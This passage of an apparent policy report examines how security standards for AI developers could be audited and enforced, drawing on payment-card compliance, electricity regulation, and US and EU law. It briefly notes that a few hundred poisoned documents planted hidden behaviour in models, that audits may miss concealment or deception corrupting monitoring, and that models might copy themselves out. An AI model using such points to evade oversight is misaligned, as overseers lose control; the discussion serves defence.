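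The council qualifies two kinds of outside checker. Assessors visit the organisation, examine its systems and interview staff. Scanning companies probe its computers over the internet for known flaws. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, explain that merchants may need an on-site audit only if they handle more than about a million card transactions a year, and always need one if they handle more than six million. The great majority of merchants fill in a questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan.

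The council leaves enforcement to the card brands, which each decide who needs an assessor and what fines to impose. A merchant sends its reports to the bank that handles its card payments, and it can lose its account if it doesn't comply. The banks answer to the card brands in the same way. The scheme is enforced through contracts, and shops accept the terms because few can afford to stop taking cards. AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the merchant's bank to enforce a security standard on them.

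### How long companies stay compliant

Verizon's assessors often visit a company some months before its annual assessment, which shows whether the company keeps its controls in place when no certificate is at stake. In Verizon's 2015 report, 80% of organisations failed this interim check, according to Digital Transactions. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reports that the share in full compliance then rose to 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 52.5% in 2017. By 2019 the share had fallen to 27.9%, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

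Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* concludes that fewer than half of organisations kept up a sustainable programme during the five years of the previous version of the standard. Requirement 11, regular testing, was the hardest to sustain. Many organisations installed their controls and then gave them little attention until the next assessment.

These figures come from about 400 new assessments a year of Verizon's own customers, and Verizon sells help with compliance. A change in its mix of customers could explain part of the fall. Full compliance is also hard to achieve when a list is long. If a standard has 250 requirements and a company has a 99.7% chance of meeting each one on a given day, it will meet all of them only 47% of the time, assuming failures are independent. With 40 requirements, the figure is 89%. This is a good argument for keeping the list short, as Braun prefers,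 and for reporting which controls failed instead of a single pass rate.

### What the scanners missed

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies by building a realistic online shop with 35 planted security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the council's rules would require a real shop to fix 26 of those 29 before passing. The team then bought or tried six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the council. After each service's first scan, the researchers fixed only what it told them to fix, requested another scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

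| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system. One company charged six times as much as the other for what seems to be the same scan.

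All six services passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. None noticed that it sent customers' passwords without encryption, or that an attacker could type database commands into its login forms. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but four let that flaw pass. This is worse than missing the other two, because hidden flaws are difficult to find from outside, and these four services ignored one they had already found.

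The team also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one flaw that should have prevented a pass on 86% of them. The danger was smaller than that figure suggests. The most common such flaw, on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on program code loaded from other companies. An attacker could exploit it only with some effort. Only 5% of the sites exposed their database, and none of those used a default password. Rahaman and colleagues also assumed that most of the sites had passed an official scan.

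The experiment with the planted flaws is much stronger evidence, although it covered only four of 97 approved companies and is seven years old. The council passed the findings to the firms that test scanners for it. The newer version of the standard requires merchants to keep an inventory of the code on their payment pages.

Questionnaires are even harder to verify. The longest one for merchants had 340 questions, and the researchers counted only 31 whose answers a scanner could check.

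### Breaches at certified companies

In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, which had passed a compliance assessment. In 2009 the payment processor Heartland disclosed an even larger theft. An assessor had found the company compliant the year before.

Defenders of the standard reply that such companies had slipped out of compliance by the time of the breach. In 2009 a Visa executive said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant when it was breached. This may be true, but it proves little, because an investigator who knows that thieves got in will look hard for a failed control, and in 2019 even ordinary interim checks found a failed control at 72% of Verizon's customers. eWeek reported that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had Requirement 10, on logging, in place at the time. Interpreting that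 figure would require the same figure for organisations that had not been breached, measured just as strictly.

Verizon made a comparison of this kind in 2010. Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010) reports that 22% of organisations were compliant when Verizon first examined them, and that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be. That implies about 11% of the breached ones. If the 22% held for organisations in general, the breach rate of compliant organisations, relative to the others, would be

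(0.11 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.89 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 0.44.

So compliant organisations would have had fewer than half as many breaches. But one group came to Verizon to pass an assessment and the other to investigate a crime, and they probably differed in many other ways.

### The selection problem

Even with better data, it is hard to separate the effect of a certificate from the effect of being the kind of company that obtains one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are careful and half are careless. Each year 2% of the careful ones and 6% of the careless ones suffer a breach, whether or not they are certified. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones get certified, there will be 14 breaches a year among the 500 certified companies and 26 among the 500 others. Certification would seem to cut breaches by almost half.

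Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies with the most card data attract the most attackers and face the strictest audits. Companies with good logs discover break-ins that others miss. In a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme showed how simple comparisons can make security spending, or even installing updates, look harmful. Studies that accounted for each organisation's exposure and the number of attackers it faced found that better security was associated with fewer compromises.

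The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme has only five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, which a certifying body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) compared the scheme's five controls with the steps attackers took in a set of known incidents. The controls could counter most of the attack routes, but in many cases they needed support from other measures, such as backups and encryption. This finding assumes that the controls are in place and working, so it does not show that certified companies have them.

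Insurers can compare what companies say about their security with the insurance claims they later make. The British government cites a figure of 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that clients that applied secure settings automatically were about six times less likely to have an incident. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped much less unless a company used it everywhere. Both results are encouraging but open to the same selection problem. The reported effects are so large that the companies with these controls were probably doing many other things right.

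There are too few AI companies to tell whether a standard makes them more secure by counting break-ins. If a standard halved the yearly chance of a serious theft at each of ten companies, from 10% to 5%, it would take about 20 years to distinguish the improvement from luck. Drafters will have to rely on tests of whether each control stops an attack, and on auditors to check whether companies have it in place.

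### The 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the leading AI developers. The audits would cover misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Several authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing.

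The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how sure the auditor can be. RAND's Security Levels instead measure how strong an attacker the company can stop. A company's defences might therefore be weak even if an auditor has documented them thoroughly, or excellent even if nobody has examined them closely.

| Assurance level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What could still escape notice |
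|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, security documents, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Deliberate, sustained concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, decision or employee | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
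| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, auditors could already work at level 1, and Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They expected level 3 to be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

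Level 1 seems inadequate for the kind of standard Braun wants. It concentrates on one AI system, and a developer can protect its public product well but its stored weights poorly. To check the weights' security, an auditor needs at least the documents, logs and interviews of level 2.

The proposal also includes an accreditation programme for auditors. Individuals would earn a basic credential and could add specialities such as information security, and firms would qualify through their staff and their quality controls. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would set standards, inspect audits and revoke credentials. The United States created that board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

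Brundage and colleagues warn that compliance checks could decline into a checkbox exercise. Once a measure becomes a target, companies work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to represent. Inspectors from the accounting board have repeatedly complained of box-ticking by financial auditors, despite the board's powers. But if the rules are too loose, companies can shop around for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. To address this, the proposal would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change.

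A list of controls would help auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the leading AI companies, so auditors often have to judge a company against its own promises. With a list, the auditor could first check every control, then spend a fixed part of the time, perhaps a third, trying to break in by any agreed means. A company that had done only enough to pass the first part would be more likely to fail the second.

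### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, go further and argue that writing fixed audit standards for AI is actively harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict each other and quickly go out of date. Their example is ChatGPT, which within about a year gained a new underlying model and the ability to accept and produce images. An audit standard that suited the first version would have missed most of these changes. They want a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, and audits that examine how a company collects data, trains models and makes decisions, as well as the finished product.

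Auditing the process makes particular sense for security, because inspecting a finished model can't reveal whether a thief has copied it and may not reveal poisoned training data. Fixed standards are less of a problem for locks, logs and network connections, which change slowly. A board could revise those tests every two years, as the card industry in effect does, and revise the tests of model behaviour every few months.

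Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders, who ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies as the seventh most important priority in AI security. The agenda calls for both the protocols and the tools to apply them, so an auditor verifying a company's defences would still have to invent part of the method.

### What outsiders have assessed so far

Ordinary security audits are well established, and some leading AI developers commission them. The usual ones are SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls, and certification to the international standard ISO 27001. Neither was designed specifically to prevent the theft of model weights, and Brundage and colleagues found that outside checks on AI-specific risks were far less developed.

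Most AI assessments published in 2025 examined whether models could help with an attack, whether they deceived people, and whether users could get round their safeguards. A few had a wider scope. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and, separately, read a company's unredacted safety document to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In 2026 METR also investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and FAR.AI compared four companies' safeguards. These assessments are useful, but none is an audit of a whole company's security against a common list of requirements.

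Assessors usually had a few weeks or less to do their work, and some companies do not name them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the leading models. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common terms. Its first standard requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result.

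### Who pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, even if this year's is guaranteed. The card industry's guide advises merchants to look for an assessor who is "a good fit with your company's culture", and lists support and guidance among the assessor's duties. Scanning companies also have a commercial reason to be lenient. The council warns or removes them partly based on customer feedback, but a merchant that has passed too easily has little reason to complain.

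An auditor's conflict of interest is worse when it also sells advice to the client. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditors were partly judging their own firm's work. The conflict is greatest when a company certifies itself. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US regulator had delegated most of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure.

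The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported that auditors working under the normal system had found 7% of factories above the legal limit for smoke particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as a pass, and the factories then polluted less. Unlike the studies of security certificates, this was a real experiment. But the researchers made several changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed, and measuring smoke is easier than judging security.

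For AI, an oversight body could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies. Ten audits at assurance level 2 would cost $10 million a year or somewhat more, about a twentieth of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. The main difficulty is that few people have the expertise to do this work. Many of those who do have worked for the companies or own shares in them, and the body might assign someone who doesn't understand the systems. Insurers could pay the auditors instead. They would want to assess the risk accurately, but mainly the risk of losses they cover.

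Rules could also require companies to change auditors every few years, which would limit cosy relationships between auditors and the companies they check. But each new auditor would spend months learning the company's systems, and with so few firms available, companies would soon return to auditors they had used before. Each change would also increase the number of outsiders who know the weak points in a company's defences.

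Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful even if the client chose them. But an audit firm that charges $1 million cannot pay for a theft that does $1 billion of damage, and the risk of liability may lead it to refuse the riskiest clients, who need an audit most. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Capping damages at, say, ten times the fee, except in cases of fraud, would still make carelessness expensive for auditors.

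Hackers could do the spot tests. After each audit, the oversight body would choose a few controls at random for them to retest. Suppose an auditor has passed a company on 40 controls, five of which don't work. Hackers who retest six of the 40 would have a 58% chance of picking at least one of the five. An auditor with several clients would run that risk with each one. The body could also copy the experiment on card scanners by building a dummy data centre with planted flaws and sending auditors to inspect it without telling them which flaws to expect. Like attacks on draft controls, spot tests need the company's permission and do not suit staff vetting.

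Random assignment of auditors with spot tests looks like the best combination, because the Gujarat experiment used both and neither depends on winning a lawsuit. Rotating auditors adds less when an outside body already chooses them.

### Can outsiders check AI companies?

The premise is sound for most controls on networks, buildings and access, provided that the auditor inspects the systems as well as the paperwork. In one respect, AI companies are easier to audit than businesses that take payment cards. The card industry has far too many merchants to inspect, so it relies on questionnaires and cheap scans, where its scheme has the clearest weaknesses. Only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, so each could have a full audit every year.

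The premise is weaker when a company is determined to deceive. Financial audits have a poor record of detecting fraud, and the assurance levels meant to rule it out were not yet workable when Brundage and colleagues described them. Protection against the most capable states is also hard to verify, because a foreign intelligence agency with more time and money may break in where a hired team failed.

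A certificate should therefore give much more detail than the word "compliant". It could list which controls the auditor tested and when, what class of attacker those controls are meant to stop, how much access the auditor had and who chose the auditor. It should also lapse when the company makes a major change, such as moving its weights to a new data centre. A customer or a court could then see how much the certificate covers, and the company would find it harder to use last year's pass as proof that it is secure today.

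## Making a standard binding through procurement and regulation

An auditor can report that a company lacks a control, but someone else has to make lacking it cost more than installing it. Braun's fifth premise is that someone with power will do this, and American buyers and regulators have done so for decades.

### Five legal devices

The simplest way to make a standard binding is for customers to write it into their contracts and refuse to buy from suppliers that don't meet it. The Pentagon, for example, requires contractors that hold sensitive defence information to follow a set of NIST requirements called SP 800-171.

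A legislature can also name a standard in a statute. Since 2010 Nevada has required businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, the card industry's standard. When the industry's council revises the standard, the legal duty in Nevada changes without a vote by legislators. By contrast, a federal agency that refers to an outside document in a regulation has to specify the edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. AI security controls will need frequent revision, so lawmakers would have to choose between a rule that private parties can rewrite and one that may soon be out of date.

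Delegated approval is a compromise between the two. A private body drafts the standard, and a government agency either approves it, which makes it binding, or sends it back. The American electricity industry has worked this way since 2007.

Under licensing, a company may not operate until a regulator approves it. American nuclear plants need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can change, suspend or revoke it if a plant fails to meet requirements. An AI licence could cover training a model above a certain size, or releasing one. The regulator could act before a theft occurred, but a slow or understaffed regulator could delay the whole industry.

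The European Union uses a presumption of conformity. An EU law states a requirement in general terms, such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity". The European Commission then asks one of the official standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a detailed standard. Once the Commission publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the law it covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. A company may ignore the standard but must then prove in some other way that it meets the law, which most companies find harder.

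### How voluntary electricity rules became law

On 9 November 1965, a badly set safety device in Ontario disconnected a heavily loaded power line. The current shifted to neighbouring lines, which disconnected in turn, and more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost power. The US government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and in 1968 the utilities set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write them.

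NERC could not force companies to comply. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow its rules, and that NERC asked for legislation giving it enforcement powers. Utilities had poor incentives to comply because one that trimmed the trees under its lines paid the whole cost, while its neighbours shared the benefit.

The second great blackout came on 14 August 2003. An Ohio utility had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. Three lines sagged into the trees and failed, and the failures spread until about 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that the utility had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. The first of their 46 recommendations was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties.

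Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The procedure has five steps:

1. A team made up mostly of industry experts drafts a standard and takes public comments.
2. Members vote in groups, which include transmission owners, generators, large customers and regulators. The standard needs two-thirds of a weighted vote, so no group can pass it alone.
3. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the utilities, adopts the standard and sends it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).
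4. FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject.
5. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and impose fines, which FERC can review. The 2005 Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day.

NERC's first standards became mandatory in June 2007, and FERC approved the first set on cybersecurity in January 2008. FERC also told NERC to remove language that let companies use "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply. It took a regulator with real power to close this gap, which is the same kind that "where possible" leaves in the federal practices on AI agents.

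FERC can also speed up the writing of standards. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November. Fines for violations can be large. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million over 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

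But companies still write the rules that bind them. A 2019 review by Congress's auditors, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that the electricity standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards body recommends. It is also unclear how much the 2005 Act has improved reliability. The north-east has had no comparable blackout since 2003, but that blackout came 38 years after the one before it, so 23 years without another is weak evidence that the Act helped.

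The electricity case is still the best model for Braun's list. Mitch and colleagues describe the power grid as a system in which one careless utility endangers all the others. AI companies face a similar risk even though they are not physically connected, because a foreign intelligence agency needs only one set of leading model weights and can target the company with the weakest defences. Academics and hackers could vote on the list as groups alongside the companies, and an agency could then approve it or return it. No federal agency has powers over AI security like those FERC has over the grid, so Congress would have to create them.

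### What weakens enforcement

Mitch and colleagues compared American security schemes and concluded that a scheme needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. They also concluded that weakness in any one of these undermines the others.

Organisations may not comply with a binding standard if the regulator has too few staff to enforce it, as in US health care. HIPAA, the privacy law for medical records, covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, and at one point only 60 remained, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. For years the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread failures to comply.

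Similarly, the Pentagon let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements, but a 2019 audit found that some did not even require a second proof of identity at login.

A regulator can also be too slow. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services instead. The approval process may have led these agencies to use the services it was meant to screen.

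Rules for chemical sites failed in two ways. The Department of Homeland Security did not review its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some sites found it no longer relevant. Then in 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, so the government can no longer enforce the rules. An expiry date in an AI security law might force Congress to update the law, but it could also leave companies with no rules.

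Some of these problems would be smaller in AI. A team of 60 inspectors could assign several people to each leading developer. Keeping the inspectors would be hard, though, because the companies they inspect could offer them far higher salaries.

Mitch and colleagues say they could not determine which approach produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are. They also studied mainly American schemes and interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their ratings of the options for AI are therefore informed judgements rather than measurements.

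### RAND's four options for AI

| Option | Requirements | Checks | Penalties | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-enforced standards | Fixed controls, plus protection against hostile states for the largest models | Inspections, attacks by government testers, incident reports within 72 hours | Fines, suspended operations, public naming | Heaviest burden on companies |
| Authorisation for federal use | Stricter for more sensitive government data | Accredited assessors, regular scans, periodic renewal | Loss of federal business | Misses companies that don't sell to the government |
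| Industry certification | Controls chosen by companies and security experts | Outside audit, committee review, monitoring | Loss of certificate, public naming | Little reason to join, so probably lenient |
| Voluntary cooperation | No common minimum | Only those a company accepts | None | Uneven security |

The case for state enforcement is that the people harmed by a theft have no say in the company's security budget. State enforcement is also the only option that covers developers that would rather not take part, and it assures each company that its competitors face the same costs. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines starting at $100,000 for poor paperwork. For failures such as wilful negligence, they suggest fines starting at $10 million, which might grow by $5 million a day up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue.

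Fines of this size could change a company's calculation. In the earlier example, a safeguard cost the company $20 million a year more than it saved. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of noticing that the safeguard is missing, the fine has to exceed $80 million to make the safeguard worth buying. The most serious fine would reach that level after two weeks. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $400 million.

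The proposal sorts developers by the computing power they use to train a model. The strictest tier starts above 10^26 operations, and the lowest tier requires developers to register models below 10^23. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The lowest tier has no lower limit, so read literally, it would make students register small models that are not worth stealing. Mitch and colleagues present the thresholds only as illustrations, and the drafters of a real law could drop the lowest tier.

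Supporters of authorisation for federal use can say it forces nobody to do anything, because the government would only be protecting its own data like any careful customer. They can also say the government could start sooner because it already has purchasing rules. But the highest tier, for secret data, would require the equivalent of RAND's level 5, which nobody has achieved, so intelligence agencies would have to go without leading models for several years or ignore the rule. Mitch and colleagues wanted to build on the 2022 White House policy on secure software, which the administration has since withdrawn.

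Under industry certification, the people who write the controls also have to run them. They know which safeguards are cheap and effective, and can revise the list without waiting for an agency. Members would have to accept audits and the publication of serious failures, but a company could decline to join. The electricity industry's scheme relied on powers granted by government. Mitch and colleagues write that the payment card scheme did too, but the card brands enforce their standard mainly through contracts. Large cloud providers or insurers might be able to enforce an AI standard in a similar way.

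The argument for voluntary cooperation is strongest where nobody yet knows what to require. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines attacks that secretly change a model instead of stealing it. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Detection methods are still immature, so if a law required models to be free of tampering, no company could prove that it complied. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary NIST guidance, tests of companies' infrastructure by intelligence agencies, and exercises in which private security firms try to poison leading models. They also doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research.

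The options can be adopted in sequence. The electricity industry moved from voluntary rules to binding ones, but only after a second disaster. Congress could act before a disaster by passing a law now that takes effect later. For instance, any leading developer without a recognised certificate by the end of 2028 could come under a government regulator. That would give companies a good reason to make the industry scheme work.

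### What binds AI companies in the United States

Very little at the federal level makes an AI security standard binding yet. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) reports that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its deadline and that companies may decline to take part. The tests measure how well a model can attack others, so a company could cooperate fully and still leave its weights poorly protected. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026) points out that the order also rejected a licensing regime.

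The most important federal law on the subject, United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it through its purchasing rules. The framework must deal with insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The law requires the Pentagon to use existing NIST documents and to seek help from industry and academia, but it does not mention hackers.

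The law's definition of a covered system includes the model weights and the data and methods used to develop it, which could give the framework a very wide reach. If a company sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public, it would have to protect every copy, because a thief could steal any copy left unguarded. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) also predicts that the rules will influence security standards in the wider market.

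A purchasing condition binds only companies that sell to the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use AI on its classified networks, but Anthropic was not among them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon might therefore have no contract through which to impose the framework on Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

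Section 1513 also has no deadline, although the Pentagon had to send Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of each requirement against any slowdown it causes in AI development. Congress wants the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in which outside assessors check defence contractors. CMMC began with a law for the 2020 fiscal year and took until late 2025 to finalise.

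On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required outside assessments from November (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026)). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the review drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Critics objected mainly to the cost for small and medium-sized businesses. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wanted less reliance on assessments that capture a single moment. In October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

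The contractors' underlying duties remain in force. McGuireWoods (2026) notes that the government can still use the False Claims Act to recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. But for now the Pentagon again relies on self-assessments and some government checks, even though its 2019 audit found self-assessments unreliable. The cost to small suppliers is a reasonable complaint, but it hardly applies to leading AI developers, and the Pentagon could require outside audits for them without restoring the whole scheme.

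In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill on reporting by AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to report who can access their model weights and confirm every 90 days that their reports are still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. The bill is only a proposal, and while it would make reporting mandatory, its security guidance would be voluntary.

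States have moved faster. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework.

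SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding but sets no minimum standard for them, so a developer that promised little and kept its word would comply. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury, so they may not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence agency. The fine is also small. In the earlier example, even if the state were certain to catch the company, it would have to find more than 20 violations a year before the safeguard cost less than the fines.

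New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The Illinois law on model weights takes effect the same day.

Congress could override these laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader draft, which would override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. One national rule would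 be easier for companies to follow than several state ones. But if Congress removed the state duties before an agency had written federal ones, companies would have fewer obligations than they do today.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to protect leading models. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The duty began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

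"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice with comments from around a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although signing does not create a formal presumption of conformity. Most leading Western developers have signed at least the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show compliance in other ways.

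Under the security part of the code, each company should state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A March 2025 draft set the goal at RAND's level 3, but the final code names no level. It does list specific safeguards that companies should adopt, such as keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and guarding against a model copying itself out. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same goals.

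An auditor could check much of this, and the maximum fine is large enough to matter. The code is probably the closest match to Braun's list that already has some legal weight. But its minimum requirement is protection against non-state attackers, and companies with enough expertise to review their own security do not need regular outside audits.

Article 15 requires a different group, "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attacks including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for detailed standards by April 2025, but the work ran late. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October, and cybersecurity has a separate draft. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, largely because companies lacked standards to follow.

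The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the duties were due to start. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028. The delay did not apply to Article 55 or the code.

This is a risk of any law that relies on a standard nobody has written yet. If the drafters are late, lawmakers have to postpone the duty or leave a vague one in force, and a company that dislikes the duty has a reason to slow the drafting. The AI Act partially remedies this by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption. Congress could give an American agency a similar power, which FERC lacks.

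### When a private standard becomes law

Standards bodies usually sell their texts and hold the copyright. This matters more once the law relies on a standard, because people may then have to pay to read the rules.

The EU's highest court first ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish court asked the EU court how to interpret the European standard for such stone. The EU court ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard is part of EU law. Although a private body writes it, the Commission requests it, supervises the work and gives it legal effect by publishing its reference. The court also ruled that the presumption of conformity does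 not bind a national court in a private contract dispute, so a company that follows a standard can still lose.

In 2022 the court considered EU limits on tar and nicotine, which rely on measurement methods from the standards body ISO. The EU had never published those methods. The judges held that the methods could still bind tobacco companies, because the companies could obtain them, but could not bind the general public.

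Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU court overturned the refusal because people have an overriding interest in knowing the law that applies to them. The ruling gives people a strong argument when they request a harmonised standard, but the court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the Commission to put them all online.

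American law has moved in a similar direction. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for free once governments had made them part of the law. Federal agencies must ensure that such standards are "reasonably available", but readers may still have to pay or visit an office to see them.

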